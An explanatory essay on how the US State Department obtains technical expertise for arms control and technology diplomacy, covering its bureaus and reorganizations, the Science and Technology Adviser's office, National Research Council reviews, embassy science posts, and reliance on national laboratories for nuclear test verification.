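# Technical expertise in State Department arms control and technology diplomacy

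## What arms control and technology diplomats have to judge

The State Department conducts US diplomacy, and much of that work concerns subjects few of its officers have studied, such as warheads, nerve agents, satellites, computer chips and now artificial intelligence. The department rarely produces the technical facts it argues about, so someone there has to be able to judge whether claims from companies, foreign governments and other agencies are sound. For example, a company may tell an ambassador that its AI model is safe, or a foreign government may deny that a laboratory makes weapons.

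Two episodes from 2026 show how routinely diplomats now have to judge technical claims. Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent embassies talking points for rebutting claims about a "kill switch" in American technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, after other governments reacted badly to the administration's efforts to control AI companies' models. Diplomats can read out talking points without knowing any engineering, but they need to know some to answer a host government's engineer who asks exactly what an American company could switch off. Then in September, US officials announced plans for a US-Chinese incident line on AI risk, which Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) discuss in *Before the first AI crisis*. If Beijing ever uses the line to report that an American model is doing something dangerous, someone in Washington will have to decide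 quickly whether the report is plausible.

### The offices

The Kennedy administration set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) as an independent body in 1961, and the Clinton administration folded it into the State Department in 1999 (Kimball 2025, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*). The merger created the post of under secretary for arms control and international security, which the department calls "T".

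On paper, T was a strong office, because the presidential decision behind it made the under secretary a senior independent adviser to the president on nuclear issues, according to Schwartz and Wier (2025) in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*. In practice, they argue, the department puts its relations with particular countries and regions ahead of subjects such as nonproliferation, and T was marginalized. Presidents of both parties gave important negotiations to special envoys outside T, and some of those envoys ignored the specialists who worked under it. Schwartz and Wier both held senior nonproliferation jobs, so they have a stake in the issue. Their staffing comparison is harder to dismiss: T had the smallest staff of any policy under secretary in fiscal year 2024, and the next-smallest was almost 50 percent larger.

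The bureaus under T have been reorganized repeatedly. The Bush administration merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005. In 2010 the Obama administration moved several offices out of the merged bureau and into one for arms control, verification and compliance. Rubio recombined the two in July 2025 as the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. It is now one of five bureaus under T, which the present under secretary listed for the Senate in March 2026 (DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). The others are Emerging Threats, which deals with hostile uses of new technology; Political-Military Affairs, which handles arms sales and ties with the Pentagon; Counterterrorism; and International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs. One under secretary therefore divides his time among issues as different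 as warheads, cartels and undersea cables. The 2025 reorganization also cut staff, and its defenders say a leaner department works better.

In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed a bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technologies, with 80 full-time staff. T. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary, said the department needed "full-time specialist expertise" on fields such as AI and quantum science (Bugos, 2021, *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau*). Eliot Engel, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put a hold on the plan because he thought it treated technology too narrowly as a security matter and neglected trade and internet freedom. In 2022 the department instead opened a broader Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy.

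The 2025 reorganization split up that bureau. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) proposed moving three of its offices into Emerging Threats, together with the Office of Emerging Security Challenges from the old arms control bureau. That office had handled the security side of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*. The 2019 plan had drawn on the same office and on the department's cyber staff, so Emerging Threats looks much like the bureau that Engel delayed. The rest of the cyber and digital bureau went to the under secretary for economic affairs. It got a new ambassador in August 2026. According to Matishak's *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* (2026), it was unclear how much influence he would have over the bureau, which had lost staff as well as offices.

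### Who handles AI

No single office in the department owns AI. The main responsibilities fall roughly like this:

| Office | Reports to | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Emerging Threats | Under secretary for arms control and international security | Leads on AI threats to national security; promotes American AI security abroad |
| Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation | Under secretary for arms control and international security | Export controls on sensitive technology; an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons |
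| Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy | Under secretary for economic affairs | Supply chains, trusted technology and international standards; emerging-technology policy |
| Office of Cyber Affairs and Emerging Technologies | Bureau of Intelligence and Research | Intelligence analysis for the department |

Emerging Threats is the newest of these. The department formally launched it in March 2026 to focus mainly on Iran, China, Russia and North Korea, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026). The digital bureau has a more commercial remit, which its ambassador described at his confirmation hearing (Cassady, *Statement of Adam Cassady*, 2026). Under the 2025 plan, the digital bureau also took over the functions of the Science and Technology Adviser, the Secretary's senior adviser on science.

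The line between threats and commerce is hard to keep to in practice. If a friendly government asks whether it can safely run its power grid with an American AI model, the question belongs both to the digital bureau, which handles trusted technology, and to Emerging Threats, which handles security. Neither bureau tests models. The government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. DiNanno told the Senate that Emerging Threats' work also includes promoting American AI security as the "international gold standard", so it is not the obvious place to send doubts about that security.

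The biological weapons item in the table also depends on a technical claim. The treaty that bans these weapons has no inspection system, and President Trump has called for AI to supply one. DiNanno wants it working "in the very near term". Before the United States asks other countries to rely on the system, someone has to answer the scientific question of whether AI can tell a weapons program from a vaccine plant using data that governments would agree to hand over.

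(A note on words. An October 2026 cable told the department's staff to write "super intelligence" for AI in emails, speeches, websites and even official titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, reported. The phrase covers all AI. It does not mean AI that surpasses humans.)

### Officers who move and specialists who stay

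The State Department has two main careers. Foreign Service officers change posts about every two to four years and spend much of their working lives abroad. Civil servants stay in the United States, mostly in Washington. The department's 2013 page *Who We Are* describes this basic arrangement, which is much older than the page.

Rotating through several countries teaches a diplomat how governments stall, what a counterpart can concede and whom to call, but it is poor preparation for technical judgments such as telling an earthquake from an underground nuclear test. An officer who takes a nonproliferation job for two years will often leave just as they are starting to understand the specialists' reports. A civil servant can keep the same subject for twenty years and remember what the other side said last time. The jobs that need deep knowledge of a subject therefore tend to go to the civil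 service.

The staffing charts that the State Department sent to Congress in 2025 bear this out. For the intelligence office that follows weapons proliferation and military issues, the department planned 17 civil servants and one Foreign Service officer. For the office on cyber affairs and emerging technologies it planned eight civil servants and no Foreign Service officers, and for the lawyers who work on arms control and nonproliferation, seven and none. The watch office, which puts out alerts on breaking intelligence, went the other way, with 16 Foreign Service officers among 25 staff. (Eight people is not many for cyber and every emerging technology at once.)

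These counts don't show how technical the posts are, though, because a civil service post can be as general as any other. A State Department vacancy notice for the front office of Emerging Threats listed experience in improving office processes, developing foreign policy on new threats and managing special projects, but not a technical background. The bureau's first three leaders came from the US embassy in Beijing, public diplomacy in Madrid and the bureau for South and Central Asia, according to teiss' *US government launches new bureau to track cyber threats*. One vacancy notice and three career histories don't show who does the bureau's analysis, and experienced diplomats run most of the department. But this evidence does mean that any technical knowledge in Emerging Threats has to come from staff below its leaders.

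Specialists who stay in one job have weaknesses too. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2013) complained that civil servants also need to learn how to negotiate and how their subject fits into wider foreign policy, and that most of them never rotate out of their jobs. That leaves fewer Washington posts where younger Foreign Service officers could learn the subject. Specialists may also lack influence. Schwartz and Wier observe that the Foreign Service's "networks and culture dominate State Department decisionmaking", and they advise T to recruit better Foreign Service officers. If they are right, the department could employ many people who understand a claim and still decide the matter without them.

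### Monitoring, verification and the decision to respond

Arms controllers distinguish three jobs that news reports often conflate, and the Antarctic Treaty is a simple example. The treaty, signed in 1959, reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases and weapons tests but allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research, and it lets its members inspect one another's stations. DiNanno told the Senate that American inspectors recently visited China's Zhongshan station, the first US inspection there since 2012.

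DiNanno did not describe what the team saw, but suppose that inspectors at a station find a large antenna. Photographing it, measuring it and noting which way it points is monitoring, which means collecting data on what another state is doing. Satellites and intelligence agencies also do this, from further away.

Verification means judging whether those data fit the agreement. The inspectors' photographs alone can't show whether the antenna serves a research program, tracks satellites for an army, or does both. Deciding that takes someone who knows what an antenna of that size and type can do and someone who knows what the treaty permits. They have to understand each other, because the same hardware may be legal or illegal depending on its use.

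Officials then have to decide how to respond. They could raise the matter privately, publish the photographs, or let it drop because they want something else from Beijing that month. This is properly a political choice, which engineers can't settle. The danger is that officials will let their political aims distort the technical assessment. An official who wants a confrontation can present a doubtful reading of the data as a technical finding, and one who wants quiet can demand more proof than any monitoring system could supply.

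This has led to a long argument over who should be responsible for verification. People who negotiated a treaty have a reason to hope it is working, which is an argument for having someone else judge whether it is. Kimball notes that when the Obama administration combined the arms control and verification functions in one bureau in 2010, Senator Richard Lugar, then the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the idea. The two functions have stayed together. Under the 2025 plan, three of the merged bureau's 13 offices cover arms control, verification and compliance, and the reassurance of allies.

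### How much a diplomat needs to know

How much technical knowledge a diplomat needs depends on the task. A diplomat might, for example, have to judge an AI company's claim to the department that its new model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

An officer with science and technology literacy can recognize a technical claim, one that tests could support or undermine, and knows whom to ask about it. That is enough for most embassy reporting and for delivering a message that someone else has checked. *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, by a former State Department employee who writes the newsletter notsoforeignpolicy, describes a course that taught this kind of literacy. The course, on cyberspace and digital policy, began in 2022 at the department's training institute. It was meant for officers who might otherwise not notice when Russian or Chinese diplomats used vague language to promote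 a censored internet. According to the writer, officers who took it then sent Washington more reports on their host countries' technology plans. The writer strongly supports the bureau behind the course, and the increase shows only that officers were noticing more, though that is what literacy is meant to help them do.

Questioning a specialist takes more expertise. The officer has to ask who took part in the company's tests, whether they were really amateurs, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what result would have counted as a failure, and then recognize an evasive answer. Officials need this ability if they negotiate treaty language, approve findings that another country has broken a treaty, or would have to decide within hours whether to believe a foreign government's warning about an AI model.

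Someone doing the analysis must be able to run the tests, or to rework the company's data and find the mistake. Designing an inspection and interpreting an ambiguous sensor signal take the same kind of skill. The person with that skill need not work at the State Department, or even for the government.

Technical expertise, the ability to assess a claim on its evidence, starts with questioning specialists. Almost everyone accepts that diplomats should be technically literate and that laboratories will do much of the analysis. The main disagreement is over whether an official can question a specialist well without having been one and, if not, where the department should find officials with that background.

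One answer is that the department needs permanent experts of its own who work close to the decisions, because an official who cannot check a claim ends up trusting whoever made it. Another is that it should borrow scientists from laboratories, universities and other agencies, where they can keep their skills current. The third is that the number of experts was never the main problem, and that the department will judge better with the people it has if it has a clear mission and fewer competing offices.

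## The case for the State Department having its own experts

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, whose committees advise the US government, make the fullest argument for in-house experts. The department asked them in 1998 and again in the 2010s to review its handling of science. Both reports criticized the department, and both carried the name of the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm.

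The National Research Council's *The Pervasive Role of Science, Technology, and Health in Foreign Policy* (1999) makes the central argument for in-house experts. It says the department has to be "equipped to reach its own conclusions", particularly when "vested interests" outside it offer conflicting technical views.

The people who know most about a technology usually build it, sell it, regulate it or fund it, so they tend to have a stake in what the government believes about it. When they disagree, the department has to side with someone. An official who can't weigh the evidence must choose on other grounds, such as which agency has more clout, which company has been more helpful, or which answer suits the policy the Secretary already prefers. Asking for another opinion doesn't solve this, because the official then has to decide whether to believe it too.

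The same argument applies to any technology. The committee's list of technical issues in US relations with Europe included export controls on computers. Suppose a manufacturer had told the department that foreign rivals already sold machines as fast as its own, so controls would reduce its sales and protect nothing, while the Pentagon insisted that no such machines were on the market. Someone at State would have had to ask how each side measured speed and which machines a buyer could actually get. An official questioning a seed company about modified crops, or an AI developer about its safety tests, would need different knowledge but would be in the same position.

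The committee argued that the department needs some expertise of its own to make good use of anyone else's. It also recommended borrowing more specialists from other agencies and transferring some scientific programs to those agencies. A second committee, in the National Research Council's *Diplomacy for the 21st Century* (2015), favored permanent staff more strongly. It expected visiting fellows and loaned specialists to remain important, but saw a clear need for "a strong permanent cadre" of foreign policy experts trained in science and technology.

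### What the 1999 committee found

Science counselors are the senior embassy officers who follow research and technology in important countries. According to the committee, the department had 22 of these posts in the mid-1980s and 10 by 1999. Almost all of the 22 counselors had strong technical backgrounds, but few of the 10 did.

The department caused much of this decline itself. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Oceans and International Environmental and Scientific Affairs* (2005), the Clinton administration moved posts and money from science to environmental work. The department abolished the Foreign Service's separate career track for science and technology, and embassies gave the duties of many science attachés to economic officers.

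The department was also short of scientific expertise in Washington. The National Research Council's 1999 committee judged it strong in political and economic analysis but weak in scientific analysis. The intelligence bureau had about 130 analysts and the Secretary's policy planning staff had 16 positions, yet the committee thought each still needed at least one senior specialist who could spot technical issues and question the proposed response. The department's leaders took up scientific issues mainly when a crisis broke or a difficult conference approached.

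The committee made twelve main recommendations. It asked for at least 25 science counselors with strong scientific education and experience. The department could recruit them from universities or industry as well as its own ranks. The committee wanted an under secretary with "Scientific Affairs" in the title, responsible for science across the department, and a senior science adviser who would work in that office but could go directly to the Secretary. Outside scientists would form an advisory committee and meet the Secretary regularly. The committee conceded that earlier advisory committees had achieved little, so it asked for clear rules and a protected budget for the new one. It also wanted the department to reward successful service in scientific posts with promotion and to give more weight to scientific skills in its entrance exam.

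### What the department did with the advice

Nine of the twelve recommendations bear on expertise, and they fared unevenly.

| 1999 recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A science policy from the Secretary | Adopted. Secretary Madeleine Albright announced one in May 2000 |
| Basic scientific literacy for all officers, with promotion incentives | Half adopted. Training grew, but the incentives stayed weak |
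| An under secretary for scientific affairs | Not adopted. The title never changed |
| A senior science adviser | Adopted in 2000 with less access than proposed; the 2025 reorganization plan eliminated the office |
| A better structure for scientific work | Half adopted. The department restored a senior science post in 2000, then struggled to fill it |
| A standing committee of outside scientists | Not adopted by 2015, when the second committee asked for one again |
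| More money and posts | Half adopted. Bureaus hired more technical civil servants, but the adviser's office stayed small |
| At least 25 science counselors | Reversed. The number fell to six by 2015 |
| More specialists on loan from other agencies | Largely adopted, including embassy assignments of up to 90 days |

The other three concerned administration: passing programs to other agencies, clearing international agreements faster and modernizing the department's computers.

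The department mostly followed advice that it could carry out by making an announcement, hiring civil servants or hosting another organization's employee. It did much less when the advice would have changed who was promoted or who had access to the Secretary. Critics inside and outside the department told inspectors in 2005 that it had ignored or poorly implemented many of the recommendations, and the inspectors agreed in the Office of Inspector General's *Office of the Science and Technology Adviser to the Secretary* (2005). The restored science post, a deputy assistant secretary position, had been filled for only one of the previous four years, by an astronaut and physician whom NASA then recalled.

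### The Science and Technology Adviser

Congress created the adviser's post in a 1999 law, which requires the Secretary to designate a senior official with "substantial experience" in science and technology. Congress departed from the committee's design by having the adviser report to the Secretary "through the appropriate Under Secretary" rather than directly. The Secretary decides the post's rank and powers. The first adviser, Norman Neureiter, was an organic chemist who had been a science officer at the embassies in Bonn and Warsaw and later a Texas Instruments executive.

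By 2005 the office had three authorized staff, including the adviser, and $142,000 a year from the department. The second adviser, the chemist George Atkinson, had added fellows, interns and people on loan, bringing the office telephone list to 14 names. By his own estimate, he had raised about $9 million in outside money and help. Inspectors from the State Department Office of Inspector General admired the energy but thought much of it was misdirected. The office ranked giving the Secretary scientific advice only third among its goals. Atkinson had been traveling for much of the past year, and senior officials had learned from foreign governments about commitments he seemed to have made without telling them.

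The inspectors still thought a respected scientist's counsel was "invaluable". They credited Atkinson with helping in talks with Japan and the European Union over ITER, the international fusion reactor, and with ideas for retraining Iraqi scientists who had worked on weapons. But they wanted an adviser who was in the building when officials made decisions.

Ten years later the office was no closer to those decisions. In December 2014 it had ten positions, four of them held by fellows and a graduate intern, and its only funding was for official travel. It did not appear on the department's organization chart. The National Research Council's 2015 committee found that the adviser "had little access to the Secretary", though under secretaries were available when needed. Policy papers with technical content did not routinely reach the adviser on their way to senior officials. That may have mattered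 more than the limited access to the Secretary, because the adviser could not question technical claims in papers that never reached the office.

The committee proposed giving the adviser the status of an assistant secretary, the rank of official who heads a bureau, so that those papers would come to the adviser for comment. The department's chief economist already had this status. The committee rejected putting one science official in charge of all the department's technical work because too many bureaus had technical duties of their own, some set by law.

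The State Department Office of Inspector General's next inspection, *Inspection of the Office of the Science and Technology Adviser* (2021), found the office in worse shape. Four advisers or acting advisers had led it in four years, and only two of its nine employees had been there longer than 18 months. The most recent adviser was the dean of engineering at Purdue University, on loan under terms that barred him from officially supervising career staff. The office also had no agreed statement of its responsibilities. Staff elsewhere in the department said it had little authority to speak about the security side of technology, on which arms control depends, because it sat under the under secretary for economic affairs.

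The Biden administration then left an acting adviser in charge for most of its term. Patricia Gruber, a marine physicist from naval research, took the post in September 2023 after nearly three years without a permanent appointee (McKenzie, 2023, *State Department Appoints Top S&T Adviser After Long Vacancy*). Gruber said the role had been "far from vacant" and praised the acting adviser, who became her deputy. She had a three-year term and an office of eight to ten people (McKenzie, 2024, *New Chief S&T Adviser at State Department Looks to Expand Cadre*). The 2015 committee had asked for a larger staff, but nine years later the office was about the same size.

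In April 2025 the department published a new organization chart without the office and declined to say where the adviser's functions would go (FedScoop's *State Department reorganization impacts science, cyber bureaus*). In its notice to Congress, the department assigned those functions to the digital bureau and planned to eliminate the adviser's post, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. That bureau had no Senate-confirmed head of its own from January 2025 until August 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026).

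It is unclear whether anyone holds the adviser's title today. Gruber's term would have ended in September 2026 in any case. The 1999 law requires the Secretary to designate someone, but he could probably comply by giving the title to a suitably experienced official in the digital bureau. The adviser would then work for the head of a bureau, although the 2015 committee wanted the two to be equals.

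### Embassies and promotion

The 2015 National Research Council committee described progress since 1999 as a "tale of two States". The department had hired more people with technical skills in Washington, but its embassies had lagged behind. The number of science counselors had dropped from ten to six, and the remaining six were in Moscow, Brussels, New Delhi, Tokyo, Beijing and Mexico City. There were still ten if the count included every officer of counselor rank with science among their duties, but most of those officers worked in the economics section and had other work to do. The committee could not discover whether anyone had decided to cut the posts or whether they had lapsed.

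Over the same period, the number of more junior officers covering environment, science, technology and health rose from 143 to 223, and the number doing so full-time rose from 57 to 96. Relatively few of them had studied or worked in science in any depth, and the department prepared them with a two-week course. The committee surveyed these officers in 2014 and received answers from more than 50 embassies. Only half of the respondents said they had arrived well or adequately informed, and over 80 percent said more intensive training would have made them more effective. So more diplomats were handling scientific subjects, but most were scientifically literate rather than expert.

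The 2015 review's clearest legacy at embassies is the regional technology officers, whom the department began sending abroad in 2021. Each covers several countries, and there were six by January 2024. Gruber told McKenzie that they dealt less with universities than with industry, especially small and medium-sized firms. Such an officer will hear a lot of technical claims from companies, but may not be the right person to doubt them, because the job is to build relationships with those companies.

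The 1999 advice conflicted with the department's promotion incentives. Many Foreign Service officers believed that scientific jobs would hold back their careers, since the regional bureaus control assignments abroad and tend to favor officers who have worked for them. The 2015 committee thought this belief was out of date. Officials in the science and environment bureau had told it that competition for such posts was fierce, with 50 applications for a single regional job in Bangkok.

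But a popular job can still hurt a career, and some of what the department's personnel officials told the committee supports the old complaint. They said officers who had not served in the Middle East or Afghanistan were at a disadvantage for promotion, and few science jobs existed there. The department gave Arabic speakers, but not scientists, priority on the list of candidates waiting to join the Foreign Service, although the officials said it could choose to give scientists priority too.

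The department had never agreed that it needed more scientists. In 2005 its personnel office told inspectors that it had no quota for scientists and should not have one. The inspectors told the adviser to remove the goal of increasing the number of scientists from his plans, because recruitment was the personnel office's responsibility, but they asked that office to seek out candidates with scientific backgrounds.

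Federal hiring rules added an obstacle. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets standards for the civil service, did not count a degree in science or engineering as adequate education for jobs classed as "Foreign Affairs". An office that wanted to keep a physicist after her fellowship could find that she was formally unqualified. The 2015 committee asked the department to seek a change in the rule. The department had considered the matter before but had not acted.

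### How many experts there are

A count of the experts the department already has would help show how large the shortage is, but the 2015 committee found that the data were "not readily available". The committee estimated that "several hundred" of the department's 11,000 civil servants had the technical capability to do their current jobs effectively.

That figure is less reliable than it sounds. The National Research Council's committee worked mainly from its members' experience, presentations by officials, documents and the embassy survey, and it acknowledged that on several issues it had to rely on anecdotes, which it tried to cross-check. The definition is a bigger problem than the missing data. A count of people who are technically able to do their present jobs leaves out jobs that should be held by someone with technical expertise but aren't. For example, the front office of the Bureau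 of Emerging Threats, whose vacancy notice listed no technical background, would not affect such a count.

The committee had a firmer number for the bureaus that deal with defense, where more than 100 technically oriented staff had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, a crude but checkable measure of expertise. Many of these people had spent decades on subjects such as treaty verification and chemical and biological terrorism. In 2015 the arms control side of the department was probably the part best supplied with technical experts, which weakens any claim that American diplomats in general knew no science. But many of these experts had joined when the department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999, and they had become eligible to retire. The committee saw a chance to hire younger people with newer skills, but warned that rigid civil service procedures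 would make that difficult.

### Does more expertise produce better diplomacy?

Both committees worked for an institution that exists to bring scientists' advice to the government, so they were unlikely to conclude that diplomacy needed fewer scientists. William Colglazier, the adviser from 2011 to 2014, had also previously been the National Research Council's chief operating officer, and the year after he left, a committee of the same council recommended raising the rank of his old post. These ties are a reason to look for evidence beyond the committees' opinion, but they don't make the recommendation wrong. The department's own inspectors, who had no such ties, had also found that science got too little attention.

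The two committees offer very little evidence on whether technical experts improve results. They counted posts, ranks and degrees, and asked officials what they needed. Neither compared negotiations with and without technical experts on the team, or checked whether embassies with trained counselors sent home more accurate reports. The 1999 committee wrote that effective scientific reporting from key embassies declined after the counselor posts disappeared, but it did not measure the decline or trace a bad agreement to it. Most of the evidence also comes from the civilian side of the department's work. The embassy officers in the 2014 survey dealt mainly with climate, energy and health, and the advisory board that the second committee proposed would have covered only "non-defense issues".

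The inspectors came closer to assessing results, and their 2021 findings were mixed. The adviser from Purdue had pushed for a science agreement with Taiwan, and the two sides concluded it within months, though such agreements normally take years. But he had also complicated the government's own efforts on quantum technology by promoting research agreements with foreign officials without consulting the department's science bureau or the White House science office, which led US policy on the subject. His involvement in discussions of Chinese 5G equipment caused confusion that other bureaus had to clear up.

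Lack of technical knowledge presumably did not cause these mistakes, since a dean of engineering made them. The State Department Office of Inspector General blamed the office's unclear mandate, which supports the view that the department's structure matters more than its number of experts. The successes don't quite fit the 1999 argument either. The committee thought the purpose of in-house experts was to catch false claims by companies and agencies, but the adviser in Taiwan helped by speeding up a deal.

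Some officials also thought it wrong for the department to have its own scientists. When American agencies disagree before an international negotiation, the State Department often has to settle on a common position, and the agencies trust it to do so partly because it has no scientific findings of its own to defend. The 2005 inspectors found that the agencies unanimously regarded its science and environment bureau as an "honest and well-informed broker". If the bureau had its own fisheries biologists producing their own estimates of fish stocks, the agencies might come to see it as another rival. Many federal officials also thought the department could get whatever science it needed from bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency.

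This works well enough when the agency with the facts has little stake in the answer. The 1999 committee worried about cases where the agency has a large stake. A broker who can't judge the evidence can still find a compromise between two estimates, but if one is badly wrong, the compromise will be wrong too, and a foreign negotiator with better scientists may notice. The agencies had also called the bureau well-informed, and the bureau would have difficulty staying well-informed about fisheries without employing someone who understands them.

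The range of subjects is a harder problem for the committees' case. The 1999 list of technical issues ran from AIDS and water sharing to reactor safety and the Year 2000 computer bug. The first four advisers were two chemists, a molecular biologist and a theoretical physicist, and when ChatGPT made AI a diplomatic subject, the department was about to appoint a marine physicist. Scientific training carries over to some extent. A good physicist will know how to question a company about its tests even if she has never trained an AI model, but she is less likely to know which tests an unsafe model can pass. The committees proposed spreading specialists across the bureaus and letting the adviser call on outside scientists for the rest. That is sensible, but it requires many more people than one adviser's office, and the department would have to keep hiring as technologies changed.

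Supporters can fairly answer the complaint about missing results by pointing out that diplomacy rarely leaves a record that would show whether experts helped. If an official talks a colleague out of believing a bad estimate, the public never hears about it, and nobody can rerun a negotiation without the physicist. They can also point out that the department never tried the full program. It never had 25 trained counselors, an under secretary for science or an adviser who saw the important papers, so the adviser's poor record can't show that the program would have failed.

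That reply defends the argument against unfavorable evidence but adds no evidence for it. The record is also awkward for supporters, because the department asked for this advice twice, and Secretaries from both parties left the most demanding parts of it undone for a quarter of a century. More experts might have met the same indifference as the adviser.

The 1999 argument still holds. If two interested parties contradict each other about a fact, the department needs someone who can tell which of them has the better evidence. But the argument doesn't show that 25 is the right number of counselors, or that a Secretary would listen to them. To find out whether in-house experts are useful, one would need cases in which the department received conflicting technical claims, someone inside it was qualified to judge them, and the truth later came out. Disputes over treaty violations are the best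 source of such cases.

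## The case for borrowing experts from laboratories and other agencies

The State Department has sometimes gotten good technical advice from scientists it did not employ. In 1959, while the United States was negotiating a nuclear test ban, a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner advised the department on how to better detect underground explosions. The Pentagon's research agency then paid for a worldwide network of standardized seismographs. The State Department's *Verification Technology Research and Development Needs* (2014) described the panel's report as still "good guidance" on the main research questions.

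People who favor borrowing think a foreign ministry should usually get its scientific expertise from laboratories and other agencies. If the department hired specialists for every technology it deals with, many would have little to do in any given year and would fall behind in their fields. A seismologist maintains her skills by regularly analyzing earthquakes and explosions, and an AI researcher by training and testing models. The department has no seismic stations or computing clusters, and a scientist who wants to do research has little reason to spend a career there.

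Even the Energy Department's national laboratories have trouble keeping some kinds of expertise. Much of the knowledge needed to detect a secret weapons program comes from working in nuclear plants and has never been written down, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021). The United States shut its last plutonium production reactors in 1987 and its last American-owned enrichment plant in 2013, and people who worked in such plants are retiring. The Energy Department started a program to preserve their skills and raised its budget from $22.5 million to $60 million within a year. The laboratories are also short of data scientists, partly because technology companies pay much more. A policy bureau in Washington, which has no reactors or test sites to offer specialists, would presumably have even more trouble keeping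 them.

On this view, diplomats should concentrate on what the laboratories can't do. They know which facts matter to an agreement, and they can combine findings from agencies that measure different things and negotiate the access needed to take measurements. A laboratory may build a good radiation detector, but it can't get the detector into a Russian storage site. The National Research Council's 1999 committee wanted more experts in the department, but it accepted part of this argument when it advised handing some scientific programs to other agencies.

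### How nuclear verification works

The United States already relies largely on borrowed expertise to verify nuclear agreements, such as when it wants to know whether a country that has promised not to test nuclear weapons is secretly setting off small ones underground.

The State Department starts by telling other agencies what it needs, which its arms control specialists have done in a yearly list. In the 2014 edition, they asked for better ways to estimate an explosion's size from the tremor it causes. The usual estimate assumes that the bomb went off at a standard depth, in hard rock, in a geologically stable region, and that the surrounding rock took the full force of the blast. A country that wants to cheat can weaken the tremor by exploding its bomb in a large underground cavity. Sensors might then miss the test, or analysts might mistake it for a mine collapse or an ordinary chemical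 explosion.

The Energy and Defense Departments pay for most of the research. Energy's money comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which also maintains the country's warheads. The NNSA's nonproliferation research program received about $768 million for fiscal year 2023. At the Defense Department, the main funder is the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

Scientists at the national laboratories develop instruments and methods and try them at "test beds", sites where they can reproduce the activity they hope to detect. At a Nevada test bed set up in 2010, researchers study how the shock from an underground explosion travels through rock. At a second, set up there in 2019, they study low-yield tests and attempts to hide them. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, scientists study what outside sensors can detect from an operating reactor and a nuclear processing center. Other agencies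 can use the test beds free of charge.

Monitoring is mostly the job of the intelligence agencies and the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which watches for nuclear explosions around the world. They also have data from the international network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified.

The evidence ultimately goes back to the State Department. By law, the Secretary of State tells Congress how well an agreement can be verified, and the department reports every year on whether other countries are complying with such agreements. If a laboratory concludes that a tremor was probably an explosion and gives a range for its size, the department has to decide whether that is enough to accuse a government of a violation.

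### The National Academies study

Congress ordered a review of this system, the Energy Department paid for the review, and the National Academies appointed the committee. The members knew the laboratories well and may have been too close to them. By the second half of the study, six of the ten worked at one of the Energy Department's laboratories or had retired from one, according to the membership list in *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023). The first chair and vice chair had left by then to run the NNSA and its nonproliferation office, which put them in charge of much of the system they had been reviewing.

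Because of the pandemic, the committee wrote its 2021 interim report entirely from online meetings, without classified information or visits to the main sites, and had to leave the intelligence agencies' role for later. In the second phase, which began in August 2021, members received classified briefings and visited facilities. The final report is classified, and only the 2023 summary is public.

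The interim report describes a system that nobody manages as a whole. Officials from several agencies told the committee that they kept one another informed, and the committee agreed that coordination was "somewhat effective". But the officials relied mainly on informal contacts and personal relationships, which made the arrangement "fragile and transient". For example, if only one program manager regularly calls the State Department about the research, the department may stop hearing about it when that person retires.

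The committee also found no meaningful planning for needs 10 to 20 years ahead, although new detection technology often takes a long time to develop. The NNSA's research office planned about six years ahead. The government's joint roadmap for nuclear defense research, published in 2012, ran only to 2017, and its replacement did not appear until December 2019. The older roadmaps included deadlines, measures of success and current funding. The 2019 plan listed gaps but did not describe any work already under way to fill them.

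In 2021 the committee acknowledged that a better process might exist that it had not seen, because it had been unable to assess the coordination measures in a 2015 presidential directive. After the classified briefings, the National Academies repeated the finding almost word for word, which makes it unlikely that an effective secret plan existed.

The second phase revealed further problems. Secrecy rules, laws and agency habits kept useful data from people who needed it. Some of the computers and measuring equipment used for monitoring were nearly obsolete because agencies preferred to spend money on more immediate threats. The Pentagon, whose inspectors would carry out an arms control agreement, appeared to have no formal way to coordinate with the NNSA, which develops their tools. This was partly because the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's research arm had turned to other work. A department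 that borrows expertise depends on other agencies to maintain it, and these agencies were letting some of it decline.

The committee wanted the National Security Council to run a regular planning process with help from outside advisers. It suggested the State Department's International Security Advisory Board as one possible model for the advisory group.

### Where borrowing has worked

The system has done well at detecting nuclear tests. The National Academies found that global detection had improved since 2012, partly because scientists had learned much from the tremors of North Korea's explosions. Estimating the size of very small tests remained difficult.

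Progress on inspecting warheads has been slower. Past treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, but a future one might limit the warheads themselves. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A radiation detector could help, but its full readings might also reveal the warhead's design. Laboratories have therefore worked on "information barriers", which process the full reading and show inspectors only a simple result, such as yes or no. The inspectors have to be sure their hosts haven't rigged the equipment, and the hosts have to be sure it won't leak secrets.

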